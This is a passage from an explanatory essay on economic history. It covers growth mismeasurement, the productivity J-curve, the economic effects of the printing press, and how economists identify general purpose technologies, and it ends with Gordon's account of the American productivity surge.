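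A further error arises when a product disappears. Statisticians often assume that its price would have changed at the same rate as the prices of surviving products. This can overstate inflation if the product disappeared because a rival offered something better. Suppose surviving products account for 95 per cent of spending and their prices rise by 2 per cent, while the other 5 per cent goes to replacements that offer the same value for 10 per cent less. True inflation is 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 per cent, but the index records 2 per cent.

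*Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimates this error from changes in market share. If new products are better value than official statistics suggest, surviving products should lose market share. The size of that loss, combined with how readily customers switch, indicates how much better the new products are. Because the US census does not follow individual products, the paper uses the opening and closing of business establishments. It puts missing growth at about half a percentage point a year between 1983 and 2013, mostly from hotels and restaurants rather than manufacturing. A weakness of the method is that a new restaurant can win customers through a good location as well as better food.

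### A constant error hides no acceleration

These estimates make it likely that official figures understate long-run growth. Whether they also hide a sudden change depends on how the error moves over time:

true growth = measured growth + missed growth

Suppose measured growth is 1 per cent a year both before and after a new technology arrives. If statisticians miss 0.5 percentage points throughout, true growth is 1.5 per cent in both periods. The figures understate how rich people become, but growth has not accelerated. The error can hide an acceleration only if it grows when the technology arrives.

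For the Industrial Revolution, the required increase in missed growth is large. Better products alone would raise TFP growth from the revised 0.3 per cent a year back to Feinstein's 1.3 only if the figures missed about one percentage point more growth a year than before. If a fifth of output consisted of goods whose improvement the figures missed, the quality of those goods would have had to rise by 5 per cent a year. Even lighting improved little at that time. On Nordhaus's figures, an early gas lamp gave less than twice as much light per unit of energy as a whale-oil lamp.

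The error in growth statistics may well have grown in the early twentieth century, when Americans were buying their first cars and radios. But car prices fell fastest in the decade after 1906, when few people owned cars, so even a large error in measuring those prices would have had little effect on estimates of total growth. By the time many households had cars, prices were falling more slowly.

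### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, describe an error that does change as a technology spreads. To use a general purpose technology well, firms have to retrain workers and redesign how they work, as American manufacturers did when they rearranged their factories around electric motors. The results have lasting value. In a 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson compares this effort to putting up an office building. Accountants count the building as investment, and so as output, but treat the cost of reorganising a firm as an ordinary expense.

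A simple example shows the effect. Suppose that an economy turns $100 of inputs into $100 of goods each year. For three years it uses a tenth of those inputs to reorganise its firms. The new organisation then acts as additional capital and yields $6 of extra goods a year. True productivity, in this example, never changes:

| | Before | During reorganisation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 106 |
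| Reorganisation, not counted as output | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Measured inputs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the new organisation, not counted as input | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Measured productivity** | **1.00** | **0.90** | **1.06** |
| **True productivity** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** |

Measured productivity first falls by 10 per cent because statisticians miss part of the output. It then rises by 18 per cent because they also miss the capital that produces the extra goods. On a graph, the error looks roughly like a letter J. Once firms' hidden investment and the capital it creates grow steadily together, the error no longer affects measured productivity growth.

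The J-curve can therefore make a technology's effects look both slower to arrive and more sudden than they were. Some of the American productivity surge of the 1920s, for instance, may have been the return on earlier reorganisation that the statistics had not counted as investment. The extra goods in such a surge are real, but growth accounting wrongly attributes them to TFP instead of capital.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden capital from share prices. If investors value a firm's computers at more than their replacement cost, the difference may reflect the training and new procedures that go with them. By this method, American TFP was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. These figures could be too high, since share prices also reflect monopoly profits and investors' optimism.

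### Did better measurement explain away the slowdown after 2004?

American productivity is a good test of whether the measurement error has grown. Output per hour in the business sector rose by about 3¼ per cent a year in 1995–2004, then growth slowed by more than 1¾ percentage points. Smartphones and social networks spread during the slowdown, and some economists, including Mokyr, argued that the statistics were missing their benefits.

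Byrne and colleagues started with information technology, where they expected large errors. For example, official figures implied that the quality of computers sold after 2010 had stopped improving. The official price index for all information technology that businesses bought fell by 6.1 per cent a year in 1995–2004 and 1.4 per cent in 2004–14. Their more cautious alternative, which used detailed studies of computers and communications equipment, fell by 9.2 and 4.4 per cent. The official index therefore understated the annual price decline by almost the same amount in both periods, 3.1 percentage points in the first and 3.0 in the second.

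The effect on American output nevertheless shrank, because much of the production had moved abroad. Imports, which are not part of American output, rose from 50 to 90 per cent of the computers bought in the United States. Correcting the prices therefore raised growth more before 2004 than afterwards. When Byrne and colleagues added their other corrections, including one for hidden investment, the slowdown in labour productivity became slightly larger.

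Correcting equipment prices has even less effect on TFP, because it raises both output and capital. If equipment production makes up 4 per cent of output and grows 3 points a year faster than recorded, output growth rises by 0.12 points. If the owners of equipment receive 5 per cent of national income, the contribution of capital eventually rises by 0.15 points, and TFP growth falls by 0.03 points.

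Byrne and colleagues argue that users produce most of the benefit of free services such as internet search with their own time, much as they do when they watch television or play football with their children. Such benefits make people better off without making firms more productive. The slowdown also affected about two-thirds of industries, including wholesale and retail trade, where output is easier to measure.

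Their results are less certain for software and specialised equipment, which together made up 68 per cent of business spending on information technology in 2004–14. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $1 million in 2008 to $1,000 in 2015, yet official prices for most specialised electronic equipment had risen since the late 1990s.

Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, asked how large the missing gains would have to be. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, American GDP in 2015 would have been about 15 per cent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion a year or $8,400 per person. Syverson then made four comparisons:

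- Dozens of countries had a slowdown, and those that made or used more information technology did not have a larger one.
- The highest estimate of what internet services were worth to consumers, beyond what they paid, came to about a third of the missing output. Most estimates were less than a tenth.
- To account for all the missing output, labour productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have had to rise by 363 per cent in eleven years.
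- If workers were earning wages for making products that firms gave away, national income would exceed the measured value of output. It did, but the gap appeared in 1998, during the productivity boom, and came from unusually high profits, not wages.

Each comparison leaves room for some error, as Syverson accepts, but together they make a large hidden gain unlikely.

The J-curve does not explain most of the slowdown either. Hidden TFP rose from 11.3 to 15.9 per cent between 2004 and 2017, or about 0.3 points a year, while TFP growth slowed by about 1¼ points. Hidden investment could therefore explain at most a quarter of the slowdown, and only if it had added nothing to growth in the preceding boom. Most of the 15.9 per cent had built up by 2004, so hidden investment probably explains much less.

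## Did the printing press transform the European economy?

Johannes Gutenberg, a metalworker in Mainz, had a working printing press by about 1450. Mokyr counts the press as a macroinvention. Nobody kept national accounts in the fifteenth century, so historians have looked for the economic effect of printing in book prices, catalogues of early editions and city populations.

### What Gutenberg combined

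Chinese printers had carved whole pages into woodblocks for centuries before Gutenberg, and in the 1040s Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. Chinese writing needs thousands of characters, however, so carving a page was often cheaper than keeping a stock of type. In Korea, printers used cast metal type for a Buddhist book that survives from 1377. There is no firm evidence that Gutenberg knew of Asian type. Europeans were also printing from woodblocks before Gutenberg, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production*.

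Gutenberg's main contribution was a quick way to make type. In the classic method, a craftsman cut a letter on a hard metal punch and struck it into a piece of softer metal, leaving a hollow. He then fitted this piece into a hand-held mould and poured in molten alloy, which he could repeat to make any number of copies of the letter. The alloy of lead, tin and antimony had to be hard and keep its shape as it cooled. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) describes the right mixture as a trade secret, and the first known printed instructions for making type date from 1540.

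The other parts were easier to find. Screw presses already squeezed grapes and cloth, and paper mills had spread into Germany between 1390 and 1450. But printers needed a new oily ink, because watery ink ran off metal. Gutenberg spent more than 15 years perfecting the combination, according to Revolutions in Communication's *The Printing Revolution* (2015).

Printers other than Gutenberg may have helped develop the mass production of type. Two researchers analysed a papal document that Gutenberg printed in 1456 and found hundreds of different versions of each letter, whereas type cast from a single hollow should be nearly identical. People in Avignon and Haarlem were also trying to develop printing at about the same time. Cast type was new to Europe, but the press as a whole looks more like Usher's cumulative synthesis than an idea without precedent.

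### Output and prices

Book production was growing long before Gutenberg. Buringh and van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, estimated Western European output from the sixth to the eighteenth century and found average growth of about 1 per cent a year. AI Impacts calculates from their data that output doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years after it, which means annual growth rose from about 0.7 to 1.6 per cent. However, each data point covers the previous hundred years of production, so it is impossible to tell from the series whether this increase took five years or fifty.

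The number of printed copies is uncertain. Johan Fourie's *What is an Incunabulum?* estimates about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next century, a fivefold rise in yearly output. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein put the total for the first fifty years at nearly eight million, a figure Rubin (2012) repeats in *Printing and Protestants*. The British Library's catalogue lists about 28,000 editions from before 1501. Eisenstein's total implies roughly 290 copies per edition and Fourie's about 720, so much of the disagreement may be about the size of a typical print run and how many editions have been lost.

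Prices are a better guide to performance. In Dutch data, the real price of a book fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, or about 2.2 per cent a year. Over the next three centuries it fell only from a third to a sixth of its 1450 level, or about 0.2 per cent a year. English prices fell by three-quarters by 1530, then settled at about a third of the old level until the late 1700s. Dittmar notes that printing technology hardly changed between 1500 and 1800. Much of the gain from printing therefore came early, unlike the gain from the steam engine, which engineers were still improving a century after Watt.

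Later work by Dittmar and Skipper Seabold suggests a longer first phase. Axios' *Gutenberg's legacy and populism* (2019) reports their finding that book prices fell by 1.7 per cent a year for more than a century, a rate that lowers a price by 82 per cent in 100 years. The sources all show books becoming several times cheaper within about a century, but they differ on whether most of the fall was over by 1500.

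### Did cities with presses grow faster?

Dittmar looked for the press's wider economic effects in city growth. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of 1,811 historic European cities. Dittmar compared these cities with others, using populations recorded every hundred years and allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities, capitals and political institutions. In a second comparison, Dittmar followed 202 cities from 1300 to 1800 and allowed each its own average growth rate.

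| Cities compared | Extra growth of cities with early presses, 1400–1500 | Extra growth, 1500–1600 |
|---|---|---|
| All cities with data | 7% | 21% |
| The 202 cities followed from 1300 | 9% | 40% |
| Ports among the 202 | 31% | 301% |
| Other cities among the 202 | −4% | 11% |

Only the results for 1500–1600 in the first three rows are statistically significant. Dittmar concluded that the early adopters had no advantage before they adopted printing, but the estimate of that earlier advantage, 7 per cent, has a margin of error from about −8 to 25 per cent, so it could have been as large as the later one.

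Dittmar explains the difference between ports and other cities by arguing that printed books taught skills that merchants could use. Ports had the most long-distance trade, so they had the most to gain. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade, and in 1494 Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping. Hundreds of merchants' manuals followed by 1550.

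But this result depends on 16 ports with presses and 29 without. An effect of 301 per cent means that a press made a port four times as large as it would otherwise have been, which is hard to believe. Trade with the Americas and Asia also changed the fortunes of many ports in the sixteenth century. Dittmar controlled for Atlantic ports as a group, and leaving out English cities, including London, did not change the results. With so few ports, though, a handful of unusual cities could still have a large effect on the estimate.

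It is also unclear why the benefits stayed local. Contracts from the late 1500s show that carrying books about 360 kilometres added 20 per cent to their price, so a distant buyer would still have kept most of the gain from cheaper printing. But small shipments cost far more to carry, and printers seldom sent pamphlets and price lists to other cities. Dittmar adds that print shops brought scholars, merchants and craftsmen together, a benefit that printers could not ship elsewhere.

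### Distance from Mainz

Printers may have chosen cities that were going to grow anyway. To deal with this, Dittmar used distance from Mainz as an instrument, something that influenced which cities got a press but had no other effect on their growth. Gutenberg's former apprentices and their pupils carried the secret of type outwards from Mainz, so nearby cities tended to get presses first. The estimate is a ratio:

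effect of a press = (fall in growth with distance) / (fall in the chance of a press with distance)

A city twice as far from Mainz was about 4 percentage points less likely to have an early press, and its population grew about 2 per cent less between 1500 and 1600. If presses were the only reason for the slower growth, we can divide 2 by 4 to estimate that a press raised growth by about 0.5 on a logarithmic scale. With unrounded figures, Dittmar got 0.58, or 78 per cent more growth. On this basis, printing accounted for 68 per cent of European city growth in that century, compared with 18 per cent on the simpler comparison.

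The larger estimate is very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about 1 per cent extra growth to more than 200 per cent.

The checks on the instrument are also weak. For the instrument to be valid, cities near Mainz should not have been growing faster before printing spread. The estimated fall in growth with distance from Mainz was steeper in 1400–1500 than in 1500–1600, but the estimate for the earlier period was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. An earlier version of the paper, which allowed for differences between countries, found the opposite pattern. The data can't show whether cities near Mainz already had an advantage.

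Dittmar also repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg and found no significant effect, but these estimates are so imprecise that they could hardly have been significant. The estimate for Paris is −14 on the same logarithmic scale, with a margin of error of more than 200 in either direction.

The Reformation is another possible problem for Dittmar's estimate, because Rubin used the same instrument to explain the spread of Protestantism. Martin Luther's 30 publications of 1517–1520 sold more than 300,000 copies. In Rubin's 2012 draft, an early press made a city 52 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1530 and 29 points more likely by 1600. In the published version, Rubin (2014), the estimated effect is 29 points or more. If Protestantism affected growth, Dittmar's estimate may include that effect as well as the effect of merchants'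 manuals.

This seems unlikely to explain the whole result. When Dittmar also allowed for distance from Wittenberg, where Luther's movement began, the estimates hardly changed. Davide Cantoni found no sign that Protestantism made German cities larger. The link between printing and religion may also be specific to Germany, according to *The reformation and the book*. The influence also ran both ways. In *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire*, Binzel, Link and Ramachandran (2023) found that printing in everyday languages rose sharply right after 1517, on secular as well as religious subjects.

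Some printing cities probably lost much of their gain to religious conflict. During the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648, the output of German presses fell by roughly 80 per cent. From 1500 to 1800, German cities with early presses grew more slowly than those without.

Dittmar's evidence makes it plausible that printing had some effect on city growth. About 20 per cent is a more sensible guide than 78 per cent, though the doubt about earlier growth applies to both.

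### Can population stand for growth?

Dittmar used population because nobody has income figures for individual cities. Wage records reach back to the early 1400s for only eight cities, and all eight had early presses, so they can't be compared with cities that didn't. In most early modern cities, more people died than were born, so these cities grew only by attracting migrants, who usually went where they could earn more.

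City growth does not necessarily mean higher incomes, however. Higher productivity can increase a city's population but leave income per person almost unchanged if migrants keep arriving until wages fall back to the level elsewhere. Printing cities may also have attracted migrants who would otherwise have gone to another city, much as a railroad can move business between counties. The comparison would then count the same people twice, as a gain for one city and a loss for the other. Dittmar's calculation of the 18 and 68 per cent shares rests on the assumption that this did not happen.

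### Books as a share of spending

The economic historian Gregory Clark found no sign that printing raised productivity in the economy as a whole, and Dittmar quotes him calling the effect "unmeasurably small". Clark's explanation is that printing saved much labour per copy, but few people bought books. A scribe copying 3,000 words a day needed about 37 days for a 250-page book, yet books accounted for only about 0.11 per cent of English national income in the 1550s.

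Clark put productivity growth in English book production at 2.6 per cent a year between the 1450s and the 1550s, as fast as in cotton textiles during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying this by books' share of income (0.0011), as Crafts did for steam, gives a gain to the whole economy of about 0.003 percentage points a year, or 0.3 per cent over a century. This is probably too high, because growth of 2.6 per cent a year implies a thirteenfold rise in productivity over the century, while the English price data suggest a fourfold one. England was a minor centre of printing, but a country that spent ten times as large a share of its income on books would still have gained only about 3 per cent.

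Clark's and Dittmar's calculations can both be right because they measure different things. Clark measured how much people saved on books, while Dittmar looked for what they gained from reading them and from living near people who did. A merchant who learned to calculate interest from a cheap manual might earn more for life, but the extra earnings would not be counted as productivity in printing.

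Faster city growth could also have little effect on national averages. Suppose one person in ten lived in a city and produced 50 per cent more than a villager. Cities with early presses had 58 per cent of Europe's urban population in 1500. If printing made those cities 21 per cent larger, it moved about 1.2 per cent of the population into cities and raised output per person by about 0.6 per cent over a century, which is too small a change for any surviving records to reveal.

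English data are consistent with this, since Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600. Printing may have helped start the growth that followed, but after a delay of 150 years, many other causes are possible. Mokyr (2020), in *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation?*, accepts that the press put scribes out of work, but judges that innovation before the Industrial Revolution was too weak to affect growth much.

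### A communications revolution?

Many historians care more about how printing affected knowledge than about how it affected output. Eisenstein complains in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* that many studies of the last five centuries do not mention printing. In her larger work of 1979, she argued that printing changed intellectual life within decades. Each handwritten copy added new mistakes, whereas a printed edition gave hundreds of readers the same text, and they could report errors for the printer to correct in the next edition. Scholars could also own many books and compare them, which helped them notice contradictions and combine ideas.

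Adrian Johns objected in 1998 that early printed books were often unreliable. Printers pirated one another's work and made mistakes on a large scale. The "Wicked Bible" of 1631 left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery. In Johns's view, people came to trust print only after printers, booksellers, authors and learned societies had spent generations building rules and reputations. Eisenstein and Johns debated the question in 2002, in her *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* and his *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*.

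They disagree mainly over whether reliability came with the press or people had to add it. Johns better explains why the economic effect was slow, because a merchant or engineer gains little from a manual he cannot trust. But the press itself made errors easier to find and discuss by producing hundreds of identical copies, even of a flawed text.

Printing also created new reasons to write by hand. The literary scholar Peter Stallybrass points out that William Caxton's first dated work in England, from 1476, was an indulgence, a church document remitting punishment for sins, with blank spaces to be filled in with buyers' names. In an interview described in History Unplugged Podcast's *Why the Information Revolution Would Happened in Europe*, the historian Paul Dover goes further and argues that cheap paper and a great increase in manuscript writing would have transformed the use of information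 even without Gutenberg.

### Competition among printers

Evidence on competition supports Johns's broader point that the effects of the press depended on how people organised its use. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years, and many cities had only one printer. Dittmar and Seabold found that when another printer entered a city, book prices fell by 25 per cent within a decade.

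Competition among printers also affected what people could read. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold studied European cities between 1454 and 1600 and found that those with more competition printed more books on business skills and more Protestant books. Cities that printed more books on business skills grew faster, and those that printed more Protestant books were more likely to change their institutions.

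Printers might have gathered in promising cities, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of printers, since the date of a death has little to do with a city's prospects. In *New media, competition and growth*, Dittmar used records of more than 7,000 firms to show that a printer's firm produced much less after the printer died, but new firms entered and competition in the city stayed higher. The links between competition, content and city growth held up when Dittmar and Seabold relied on these deaths. The evidence from deaths is more convincing than the evidence from distance because it compares cities that already had the technology.

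Universities and governments mattered too. In a preliminary draft of *The Economic Origins of Modern Science*, Dittmar (2019) found that professors' salaries rose relative to skilled wages after printing spread, most of all in the sciences. Scientific activity and invention began to grow particularly in cities where rulers competed with one another and printers worked alongside universities.

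## Which technologies were general purpose?

Economists disagree about whether the printing press was a general purpose technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, reserve the term for methods "important enough to have a protracted aggregate impact", and nobody has found such an impact from printing in output data. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2017), in *General purpose technologies in theory, application and controversy*, include the press because they judge a technology by how widely people use it and what further inventions it makes possible, regardless of its effect on national output.

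### Why inventors may wait for each other

In a 1995 paper, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the three criteria for a general purpose technology: wide use, continuing improvement and further invention in the sectors that use it.

The last criterion creates a feedback loop. A better electric motor gives toolmakers more reason to design machine tools around motors. Each new electric tool enlarges the market for motors, which gives manufacturers more reason to improve them. The improved motors then help users in other industries too.

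The same feedback can also stop firms from investing at all. Suppose that a motor maker and a toolmaker can each spend $10 million on a new design. If both do, each takes in $15 million and makes a profit of $5 million. If only one does, it takes in $4 million and loses $6 million. Each firm will invest only if it thinks the chance that the other will invest is above about 55 per cent, so both may wait even though both would gain by going ahead. Even if both invest, they will probably spend too little, because neither can charge for all the benefits that its invention brings to others.

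Incentives only partly explain invention. *Knowledge Diffusion and Crossover Inventions*, a study of how American inventors applied electricity in other industries between 1890 and 1910, found that technical training and institutions of higher learning were more important than knowledge passing from one industry to another.

### Why output might fall first

Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg built a growth model in which a new general purpose technology is useless until firms have developed enough components for it. In a simplified version, 100 workers each make one unit of goods a year. The new technology would raise each worker's output to 1.3 units, but only after 50 person-years of work on components. If ten workers do that work, output falls to 90 for five years and then jumps to 130 when they return to production. The J-curve in productivity statistics also starts with a diversion of effort,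 in that case into reorganising firms.

A single dip and surge occurs only if every sector adopts the technology at once. In a later version of the model, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1996) let sectors adopt the technology one after another, as happened with the transistor. Each adoption then brings its own slow phase and fast phase, and sustained growth comes at the end.

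The dip in output can be no larger than the share of resources that people divert from production. A 2 per cent dip would require about 2 per cent of the workforce to leave production. That is hard to imagine for steam in 1800, when it was still a tiny part of the economy.

Bekar and colleagues object that in the early models, only one general purpose technology exists at a time, and everybody recognises it on arrival and can foresee its value. If several technologies overlap, a dip in growth from one can cancel a surge from another. Carlaw and Lipsey built a model with overlapping technologies in 2011, and their simulations showed no consistent link between a technology's arrival and a change in growth.

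Jovanovic and Rousseau found that American productivity growth tended to be lower in the eras of electricity and information technology than at other times. But they dated the electrical era from 1894 to 1930. That period includes the slow decades and the surge of the 1920s, and leaves out the many electrical products that came later.

### From bronze to the laser

Bekar and colleagues apply the label to writing, bronze, the three-masted sailing ship, railways, electricity, computers and lasers, among others. They keep the three criteria and add that the technology must start out crude, develop alongside a group of supporting technologies, make possible some inventions that change society or politics, and have no close substitutes.

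On this definition, a general purpose technology need not appear suddenly. The three-masted ship, for example, combined three kinds of sail that shipbuilders already knew. It opened regular ocean trade, which encouraged joint-stock companies and marine insurance. A macroinvention also need not be general purpose. Bekar and colleagues leave out spectacles and the hot-air balloon, which Mokyr counts as macroinventions. A technology can also become general purpose gradually. In the view of Bekar and colleagues, the electronic computer clearly did not qualify in 1950 and clearly did by 1990, with no obvious date when it began to.

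Not every technology on their list clearly meets their own requirement that there be no close substitutes. Boats were a close substitute for railways wherever they could carry the freight, so whether railways qualify depends on the country and the kind of traffic.

The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018), an official American summary, lists the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering as general purpose technologies. Bekar and colleagues might well exclude chemical engineering, because they separate technologies from the general principles used to develop them.

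### Measuring generality with patents

Patents offer a way to check such lists. An American patent cites earlier patents on which it builds, and the patent office sorts inventions into classes by technology. If patents in many classes cite an invention, it was probably useful for many purposes. The usual measure is the generality index:

G = 1 − sum over all classes j of (sⱼ)²

Here sⱼ is the share of an invention's citations that come from class j. Take two invented patents with ten citations each:

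| Class of the citing patents | Patent A | Patent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 4 | 9 |
| Textiles | 3 | 0 |
| Printing | 2 | 1 |
| Medicine | 1 | 0 |
| **Generality index** | **0.70** | **0.18** |

For patent A, the index is 1 − (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.70. For patent B, it is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. The index is the chance that two citations drawn at random with replacement come from different classes. It tends to be too low for patents with few citations, so researchers often multiply it by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of citations. This raises the two scores to 0.78 and 0.20.

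The result depends heavily on how the patent office draws its classes. If it split chemicals into three classes, and three of patent B's nine chemical citations fell into each, B's index would rise from 0.18 to 0.72. B would then appear more general than patent A, although neither invention had changed.

Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) ran into this problem in *Uncovering GPTs with Patent Data*. They started with nearly three million American patents from 1967–1999 and concentrated on the 780 most cited, which had about 205 citations each. When they ranked these by generality alone, most of the top patents were chemical. One possible reason is that the American system divides chemistry into many closely related classes but gives some fields of physics only one. But the international classification produced a similar ranking, so the American classes can't be the whole explanation.

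Their other indicators gave different results. Patents with unusually long delays before citation were mostly in older, slow-moving fields such as packaging. Patents cited by fast-growing classes were nearly all in computing and communications. Hall and Trajtenberg therefore looked for patents in the top fifth of the 780 on all three of these measures: their own generality, the generality of the patents that cited them, and growth in their class over the next five years. They repeated the search with five ways of classifying citations, by technology or by industry.

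This left 20 patents. Eighteen concerned information and communication technology, including seven for object-oriented or windows-based software and four for internet commerce and communication. The other two were for surgical sutures and for a process useful in making paper and treating sewage.

The result fits the usual view of the period, but the method favoured data-processing patent classes because it selected for growth and they were among the fastest growing. Some of that growth had little to do with invention, since semiconductor firms were building up patents to protect themselves in lawsuits.

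### Was electricity general?

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied citation measures to electricity, which most economists regard as the clearest case. They sorted 1920s patents owned by publicly traded American companies into electrical, chemical, mechanical and other inventions. They then looked at which patents cited them between 1976 and 2002.

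The electrical patents were broader in scope than the others and seemed more original, because they relied on fewer earlier patents. But later patents cited them less often, from a narrower range of fields, and for a shorter time. Only two of the ten most general patents were electrical, though two more used electricity as a source of power. Moser and Nicholas concluded that chemicals met the criteria for a general purpose technology at least as well as electricity did, and that broad scientific advances, not electricity alone, had raised productivity in the 1920s.

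The half-century gap between the patents and the citations is a serious weakness. American patents did not list citations until 1947, and computerised records begin only in the 1970s, so historians must reconstruct the influence of older patents from much later ones. Suppose that two patents from 1926 each influence 100 later inventions, but this influence halves every ten years for one and every twenty years for the other. After fifty years, only about 3 of the inventions influenced by the first patent are still to come, compared with 18 for the second. A count that starts in 1976 would make the second look almost six times as important. If electrical engineers replaced their designs faster than chemists did, the method would understate the influence of electrical patents in the same way.

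*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (Kander, Enflo and Schön 2007) objects that inventors stop citing knowledge once it becomes common. Someone patenting a new lamp or microchip, for example, would not cite the electrical patents of the 1880s. Bekar and colleagues add that many of the changes in factory layout that electric motors made possible were never patented. They also question the patent classes, since one of the most general inventions was an electrical contact that owed its advantage to a silver-copper alloy and could count as either electrical or chemical.

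These are good reasons to distrust a low score for electricity, but they don't show that a better measure would give it a high one. Basic chemistry becomes common knowledge too, and the critics don't explain why this should have lowered electricity's score more than chemistry's.

Kander and colleagues used Swedish energy data for a different test. A factory that switches to electricity appears to use energy more efficiently because the losses move to the power station. To correct for this, they counted the fuel that a power station would have burned to supply each industry. Energy productivity still rose with electricity use in the machinery and chemical industries between 1936 and 1987. This suggests that electricity helped these industries reorganise production, but we can infer little from it about how many inventions electricity prompted.

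*Unravelling the Trail of a GPT* (Petralia 2017) avoided the gap in citations by using evidence from the period. Electrical and electronic inventions rose from 1.1 per cent of American patents in 1850 to 6.5 per cent in 1890 and 9.6 per cent in 1930. Nearly two-thirds of the increase had come by 1890, when hardly any factories used electric motors, so inventors were decades ahead of most users.

*Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data* (Petralia 2020) gives a fuller version of the method. It uses growth in patenting to measure a technology's scope for improvement, and searches the text of patents for the technology's vocabulary to see how widely inventors used the technology. It also measures how well the technology combines with others. Petralia used these measures to reassess electrical and computing patents, and concluded in the 2017 paper that electricity did meet the criteria.

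This approach is better suited to old technologies, since it can detect an electrical device in a patent that cites nothing. It still misses businesses that use a technology without inventing anything, such as a bakery that installs a motor. Petralia also found that incomes and wages were higher in American counties where electrical invention had spread, after allowing for other differences such as mineral deposits. But prosperous places may have attracted inventors, so electricity may not have caused all of the difference.

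### Does economic history need the concept?

Alexander Field argued in 2008, and again in a 2011 book, that historians could do without the concept of a general purpose technology. A single-purpose invention can have a large effect on productivity, as the cotton gin did by separating cotton fibre from its seeds. A felt-tipped pen has many uses but is only slightly better than other pens. Field also doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category. He complained that economists had built the history of electricity around the dynamo, when in his view the steam turbine made commercial power possible.

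Bekar and colleagues reply that pens have close substitutes and so do not qualify. They accept that other inventions can matter just as much, and that no single device deserves all the credit. They treat electricity as a growing body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute power. They defend the category as a simplification for building models, much as economists group very different firms together as monopolies. But they concede much of Field's case when they write that the category "may or may not be useful to economic historians".

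They defend the concept in a way that makes it harder to test. In their view, historians can show that a technology is general purpose by finding the right characteristics, but failing to find them does not disprove the claim, because further research might succeed. They accept that repeated failure would make the claim doubtful. They also reject the test that Ristuccia and Solomou applied to electricity across five countries, because only some versions of the theory predict a surge in productivity. Lasers are their example of a general purpose technology that fitted easily into existing businesses and caused no visible disruption.

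In Carlaw and Lipsey's model, growth would eventually stop if no new general purpose technologies arrived, because improvements to existing technologies run into diminishing returns. Economic historians have no modern economy in which to test this prediction.

The label is therefore of little use for predicting when, or how fast, an economy will grow, and economists mostly apply it after a technology has spread. Bekar and colleagues think people recognised the potential of biotechnology and nanotechnology early, but were surprised by how widely computers and the internet came to be used. Hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. Hall and Trajtenberg hoped patents could help identify such technologies early, but they chose their 20 patents using citations up to 2002. A harder test would be to rank patents using only the citations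 available in 1985, and see whether the top-ranked patents belonged to the technologies that later spread.

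## Did a cluster of inventions cause the American productivity surge?

Many economists have tried to explain why American productivity growth slowed after about 1970. In *U.S. Economic Growth since 1870* (1999), Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, asked instead why it had been so fast before then. Growth had also been slow in the late nineteenth century, so perhaps the period in between was unusual. Gordon attributed the fast growth to several groups of inventions from the decades around 1900, not to a single general purpose technology.

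### Gordon's one big wave

Gordon named four groups of inventions:

- electricity, including motors, lighting and household appliances;
- the internal combustion engine, which led to cars, aircraft, motorways, supermarkets and suburbs;
- chemistry, including plastics, petrochemicals and medicines;
- communication and entertainment, from the telephone to television.

Gordon added running water and sewers as a fifth group when considering welfare instead of productivity. The distinction matters because GDP does not count longer lives. *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Crafts 2016), a paper named after Gordon's book of the same year, found that allowing for falling death rates raises growth substantially, especially between 1929 and 1950.

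The book's estimates of TFP growth, which Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, summarise, show a single long wave:

| Period | TFP growth (% a year) | Share of labour productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 0.46 | 31% |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 | 67% |
| 1970–2014 | 0.64 | 40% |

Fifty years of growth at 1.89 per cent a year multiplies the output from given inputs by about two and a half, while growth at 0.46 per cent would raise it by only about a quarter. Output per hour followed the same pattern. Gordon (2018), in *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*, put its growth at 2.82 per cent a year in 1920–1970, 1.75 per cent in 1970–2006 and 0.97 per cent in 2006–2016.

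By the 1950s the first power stations and petrol engines were some seventy years old. Gordon attributes the delay in productivity growth to the time it took to develop and spread everything that followed from these inventions. The combustion engine, for example, had its full effect only once the country had motorways, suburbs and supermarkets. He considers most later inventions less fundamental. The video recorder, for instance, combined television and film but changed less than either.

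In *Interpreting the "One Big Wave" in U.S. Long-Term Productivity Growth*, Gordon also proposed that limits on immigration and imports contributed to the surge by temporarily raising American wages, which encouraged firms to become more productive. David and Wright had made a similar argument about factories in the 1920s.

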